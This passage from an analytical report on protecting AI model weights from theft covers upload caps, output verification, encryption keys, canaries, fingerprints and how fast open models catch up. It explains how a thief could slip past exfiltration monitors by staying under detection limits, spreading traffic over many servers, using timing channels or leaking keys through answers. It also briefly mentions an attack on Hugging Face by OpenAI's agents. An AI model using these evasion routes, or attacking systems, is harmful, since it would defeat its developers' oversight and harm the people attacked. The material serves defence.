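With verification, the developer has plenty of time even if the thief compresses the file. The last row shows that a safe margin can disappear without anyone attacking it. Traffic to a successful product can easily grow tenfold, so the developer would have to recalculate the transfer time whenever traffic rises or a smaller model goes into service.

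These margins assume that something detects the leak within three days. But the 0.5 percent in the calculation is, by definition, what can leave without setting off the verification system. A thief who stays below that limit may never trigger that system, so another sensor has to catch him, perhaps one that detects the original break-in or the program that alters the answers.

If the other sensors had an independent 1 percent chance of detecting the thief each day, they would catch him during a 200-day transfer about 87 percent of the time, but during a 20-day transfer only about 18 percent of the time. Compression therefore matters little if the developer reliably detects leaks within three days, but it matters a great deal if detection depends on luck. If no sensor can detect the thief, even 200 days may not be enough to catch him.

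The monitor detects a thief more often and sooner when the thief leaks data faster. On Qwen3-32B, it caught only 6 percent of streams at 0.010 bits per token, with a median time to an alarm of 204 answers. At 0.047 bits per token, it caught all of them, and the median fell to 30 answers. At that rate, 30 answers of average length would carry about 80 bytes, so almost the entire file would not yet have leaked, though the developer would still have to act on the alarm.

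### Ways around the limit

The formula assumes that a single channel carries everything leaving the building, but a thief can use many servers at once. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. Suppose each server has its own limit of one gigabyte a day. Stealing two terabytes through one server would take more than five years, but all 10,000 together could send ten terabytes a day and finish in under five hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the total outflow, at a point that all the servers' traffic passes through.

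That point then becomes a target. A cable with low physical capacity is much harder to tamper with remotely than a router setting. Independent counters also help because the intruder has to defeat all of them, but as with firewalls, a second counter adds little if it shares the first one's flaw.

Verification also requires that the verification server run the right code, that the logs be complete and unaltered, and that the intruder be unable to predict the sample or choose the random seeds. Because the server holds a copy of the weights, they could be stolen through it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping it almost completely disconnected and letting out little more than its verdicts. They also recommend that it send only messages that answer a logged question.

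Weights can also leave by many routes other than the model's answers. A developer's account may have permission to copy the whole weight file to outside storage, and a training program may leave a copy in a folder that everyone in the company can read. An intruder inside the data center could also send information through the timing of messages, which counting the data in the messages would not reveal. Sending answers at a steady pace reduces that risk.

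Companies encrypt their backups of the weights, but a thief who had obtained an encrypted copy from a poorly protected backup service would no longer need to send a terabyte out of the main data center. He would need only the key, which might fit into about 30 answers to customers. Replacing the key after the theft wouldn't help, since the old one would still open the stolen copy. An upload limit around the servers therefore protects the weights only if the encrypted copies are behind a similar limit, or if the keys never enter a machine that sends text to customers.

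Greenblatt points out that an intruder who controls the data center could run the model there without supervision instead of removing it. No cap on outgoing data would prevent this, but the harm would probably be less than from a complete theft, because the developer could still switch the machines off.

Some valuable secrets, such as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, are also too small for any practical cap to delay their theft. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), advances in these techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole enough of these insights could save years of work and might be able to train a comparable model without stealing any weights.

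A ten-kilobyte description of a new training method contains 80,000 bits. At 0.03 bits per token, sending it would take about 2.7 million tokens. A service that writes a trillion tokens a day produces that many in a quarter of a second. A thief may not need the network, because insights can also leak through a conversation or a glance at someone's screen. The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered such human routes highly feasible for every kind of adversary, from amateurs to the most capable states.

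Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalization, which means dividing up information so that few people and few machines hold all of it. This limits how much one leak can reveal, but it doesn't slow the leak. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but researchers need to discuss their methods to do their work. Stricter forms of compartmentalization, such as limits on researchers' travel and communication, would therefore disrupt a company's daily work more than an upload limit on those servers would.

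## What a defender can still do after a copy has left

Even a theft that takes 200 days ends with a copy outside the owner's control, and nobody can verify that the thief later deletes it. But the copy is no use to the thief until it runs on suitable computers. If getting it to run takes time, a second race starts when the transfer ends. The defender is in time if

D + M < U

where U is the time from the end of the theft to the first harmful use, D is the time the defender takes to discover the theft, and M is the time needed to make the copy less useful or less harmful.

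### Conversion time in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have long worked to a deadline of this kind. Under IAEA safeguards, they check whether a state has secretly diverted nuclear material from civilian use, and they try to discover any diversion before the material becomes part of a bomb. They can't rely on guards to stop the diversion, because the guards work for the state under suspicion.

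The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines conversion time as the time required to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. Its estimates of this time assume that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts. They exclude the time needed to transport the material to the plant and assemble the device.

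In the 2001 edition, the IAEA defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and says that it should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA also gives the goals that determine how often inspectors visit.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
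| Compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals allow more time than the rule does. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the components in ten days, 20 days before the next visit. If it chose the day at random, an inspection would have about a one in three chance of falling within those ten days. Governments also need time to respond, and if detection takes as long as conversion, they have only the time the state needs for transport and assembly.

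### How soon a thief could run stolen weights

A thief of model weights needs computers with enough memory, software to run the model, and people who can get the software running on those computers. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), today's largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, so a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights is a fair example. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a server usually holds eight of them. The full file fits in two servers, with about 250 gigabytes left for the model's working data. A version rounded to four bits per weight fits in one server. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, two servers cost about $35,000 a month.

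Smaller models need much less. GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At four bits each, the weights take up 160 gigabytes. The blogger jyn claims that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night. That overstates how many people could run it, since 160 gigabytes is several times the memory of a typical gaming card, but a small criminal group could afford the equipment.

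Software for running openly available models is free, and many engineers know how to use it. Companies such as Together and Fireworks already host other developers' models as a business, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists several open models that it tested through such companies. A stolen private model may be harder to run because the thief also needs its architecture, the order and layout of the calculations that use the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the architecture as a secret alongside the weights. The names and dimensions of the blocks of numbers in the stolen file would usually reveal much of the architecture, but perhaps not every detail.

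These requirements suggest the following times, which are rough estimates and not measurements from real thefts.

| Thief's situation when the copy arrives | Work left | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Servers ready, architecture known, software tested on a similar open model | Load the file and check the answers | Hours |
| Architecture known, no servers yet | Rent servers, install and adapt the software | Days to weeks |
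| Weights only | Reconstruct the architecture as well | Weeks or longer |

The first row corresponds to the IAEA's assumptions about a prepared state. Loading the two-terabyte file from a fast drive takes 17 minutes. The BRICKSTORM intruders, by comparison, stayed undetected for 393 days on average. If a defender took even a week to discover the theft, D alone would exceed U for a prepared thief.

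Some of the harm comes after the first use, though. A thief who wants to break into computers with the model still has to find victims and attack them, which gives potential victims time to protect themselves.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced such a race after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained one of its hacking tools. The tool, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over computers.

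| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish a first set of hacking tools, without EternalBlue |
| By early 2017 | The NSA learns of EternalBlue's theft and privately warns Microsoft |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, ransomware that uses EternalBlue to spread from one computer to the next, begins its attack |

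The NSA couldn't retrieve the exploit, but its warning let Microsoft make the stolen copy less useful. Security researchers spent the day of the April release expecting a disaster, but Fortune (2017) described the release as a dud because Microsoft had fixed most of the Windows flaws the month before.

Four weeks later, WannaCry hit more than 300,000 computers, many of which had not received the patch, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before the attack, but a patch protects a computer only once someone installs it. M therefore has to include the time the slowest computer owners take to install it.

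To illustrate how much the warning helped, suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 20 days, a made-up rate. After the 59 days they had, about 13 percent of the computers would still be vulnerable. If Microsoft had first learned of the flaw from the April publication and had somehow released a patch the same day, owners would have had only 28 days, and about 38 percent would still have been vulnerable.

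Two choices made the remaining computers easier to attack. The Shadow Brokers released a finished exploit instead of a description of the flaw, which cut other attackers' preparation time to almost nothing. Even a novice could use it, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. The NSA also kept its warning private. Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, cites a report that NSA officials failed to tell the public how severe the flaw was. A public warning might have led owners to patch sooner, but it would also have shown other attackers where to look.

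One patch could defeat the EternalBlue exploit because it depended on one flaw, but a stolen AI model can search for new flaws, so no single patch would make it harmless. Preventing the stolen file from running would be better.

### Encrypted weights and the race for the key

With confidential computing, a developer can keep its weights encrypted everywhere except inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a separate key server releases the decryption key in four steps.

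1. The sealed environment sends the key server a signed statement, which identifies the software running inside it and contains a temporary public key.

2. The key server checks the signature and compares the software with an approved version.

3. The key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back, so only the sealed environment can read it.

4. The sealed environment decrypts the weights in its own memory and runs the model.

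If a thief copies only the encrypted file, the time to first use, U, includes the time needed to get the key. The key therefore needs at least as much protection as the weights did.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one way that protection can fail. An intruder who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account can find the encrypted weights, edit the key server's access rules and give himself permission to decrypt them, without breaking the encryption or the sealed environment. Moving the key server inside the sealed environment prevents this but is harder to build. A developer can also keep the key server offline until a machine needs to load the weights. Logging every request for the key gives the defender another possible alarm.

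An intruder can also look for new flaws in the sealed environment, or exploit old ones if the key server still accepts an outdated version of the software. The arrangement does not protect an unencrypted file left over from training.

If the stolen weights are encrypted, the defender can encrypt its own copy with a new key after discovering the theft and destroy every copy of the old key. If the thief hasn't obtained the old key by then, the stolen file stays unreadable unless someone breaks the encryption.

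The sooner the owner destroys the key, the less likely the thief is to get it first. If the thief has a 1 percent chance of getting the key each day, the thief will get it first about 3 percent of the time when the owner takes three days to destroy it, and 26 percent of the time when the owner takes 30 days. If the key is on a machine that sends answers to customers, about 30 answers might be enough to leak it, and the thief could have it within seconds.

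A thief may also store the encrypted file in the hope of reading it later, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". Destroying the old key prevents anyone from stealing it later, but doesn't protect against a breakthrough in code-breaking. For example, an intruder who recorded the encrypted key as it was sent to the sealed environment might recover it if a future quantum computer broke the public-key encryption protecting it. By then, the model might have little commercial value.

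### Planted markers and model fingerprints

The owner can destroy the old key in time only if they discover the theft. Compromise recording is meant to make the theft leave evidence. Another approach is to ensure that using the stolen copy exposes the theft.

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy that does this. A security engineer adds a few lines of code to a model file and leaves it for an intruder to find. When somebody loads the model, it works normally, but the code also looks up a unique internet address. The service that manages the address detects the lookup and alerts the owner.

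The trick depends on Pickle, a file format that can run code when a program opens it. Because that ability is also a security risk, NVIDIA prefers formats such as safetensors, which store the numbers without code. A thief can disable the marker by loading the model on a computer without an internet connection or by extracting only the numbers. A careful intelligence service would probably do both. The marker is more likely to catch a careless employee or an intruder who tries out the file on the spot.

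A model fingerprint is a recognizable pattern in the model's behavior, so it survives a change of file format. The owner might train the model to give an odd reply to each of ten secret questions, then put the same questions to an online service suspected of running a copy. Suppose an unrelated model would give the planted reply to any one question once in 1,000 times. The chance that it would match exactly three of the ten is about 120 × 0.001³, or one in eight million. Further training can weaken a fingerprint, so a failure to match doesn't rule out a stolen copy.

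A match could help the owner persuade a court to shut down a company that sells access to the stolen model. But the owner has to query the model to test for a match, and couldn't do that if a state used the model only inside its own agencies.

### When open models catch up

The owner also benefits as time passes, because a stolen model loses commercial value as others catch up with it. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Epoch measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

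On average, an equally good model is free to download about four months (122 days) after a leading model's release. If a thief started copying the leading model on its release day and needed 200 days, the free model would have been available for about 78 days when the transfer ended. If the thief compressed the file tenfold and finished in 20 days, they would still have the copy about 100 days before the free model came out.

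The average can mislead about any particular model. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April. Open models therefore took 173 or 256 days to match GPT-5, depending on whether 148.2 is close enough, and the uncertainty in the scores is larger than that 1.8-point gap. A thief who took 200 days could have finished 27 days after open models caught up or 56 days before.

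Developers may also use a model internally before releasing it. If a thief began copying the model three months before release and open models caught up four months after release, the thief would have about 213 days to finish while the model was still ahead.

The lag also depends on what the thief wants the model to do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for cyberattack skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged the leading open model of that time, GLM-5.2, still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months for its successor, GLM-5.3. At that lag, a theft that took 200 days would finish at about the time open models caught up.

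Whether a model has "caught up" depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working exploits. A thief who needed a model to write exploits would still have gained from stealing one of the closed models.

### Harm that doesn't expire

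A stolen model can lose its commercial value without becoming less dangerous. A company has little reason to pay for it if an equally capable open model is available to download, but a criminal can still use either to attack a hospital. The stolen copy then adds little harm, because the criminal could use the open model instead. But the total harm may be greater, since far more people now have the same capability.

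AISI says that developers can monitor users, ban them or withdraw a model only while they control access to it. They lose those options permanently once the weights are public, as they do with a stolen copy. Users can then often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Misuse is also cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

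AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before others get the same capability. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after gaining access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, so the monthly rate rose about fourteenfold. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so the figures don't show how much harder Firefox has become to attack.

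Each patch also helps attackers, because comparing the old software with the new can reveal the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for eight of them on its own. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could also build exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organization ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. That secrecy helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

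Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The WannaCry attack is evidence for Papadatos's view, since many computers were still vulnerable two months after the patch.

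Early discovery of a theft could lengthen the preparation time. A developer that knew a thief had its model could use its own copy to look for the software flaws the thief was likely to find, and privately warn the makers of the affected software, as the NSA warned Microsoft. This would help most with software that updates automatically. It would help much less with hospital equipment that is hard to update, and not at all against a thief who wanted the model's help with a biological weapon.
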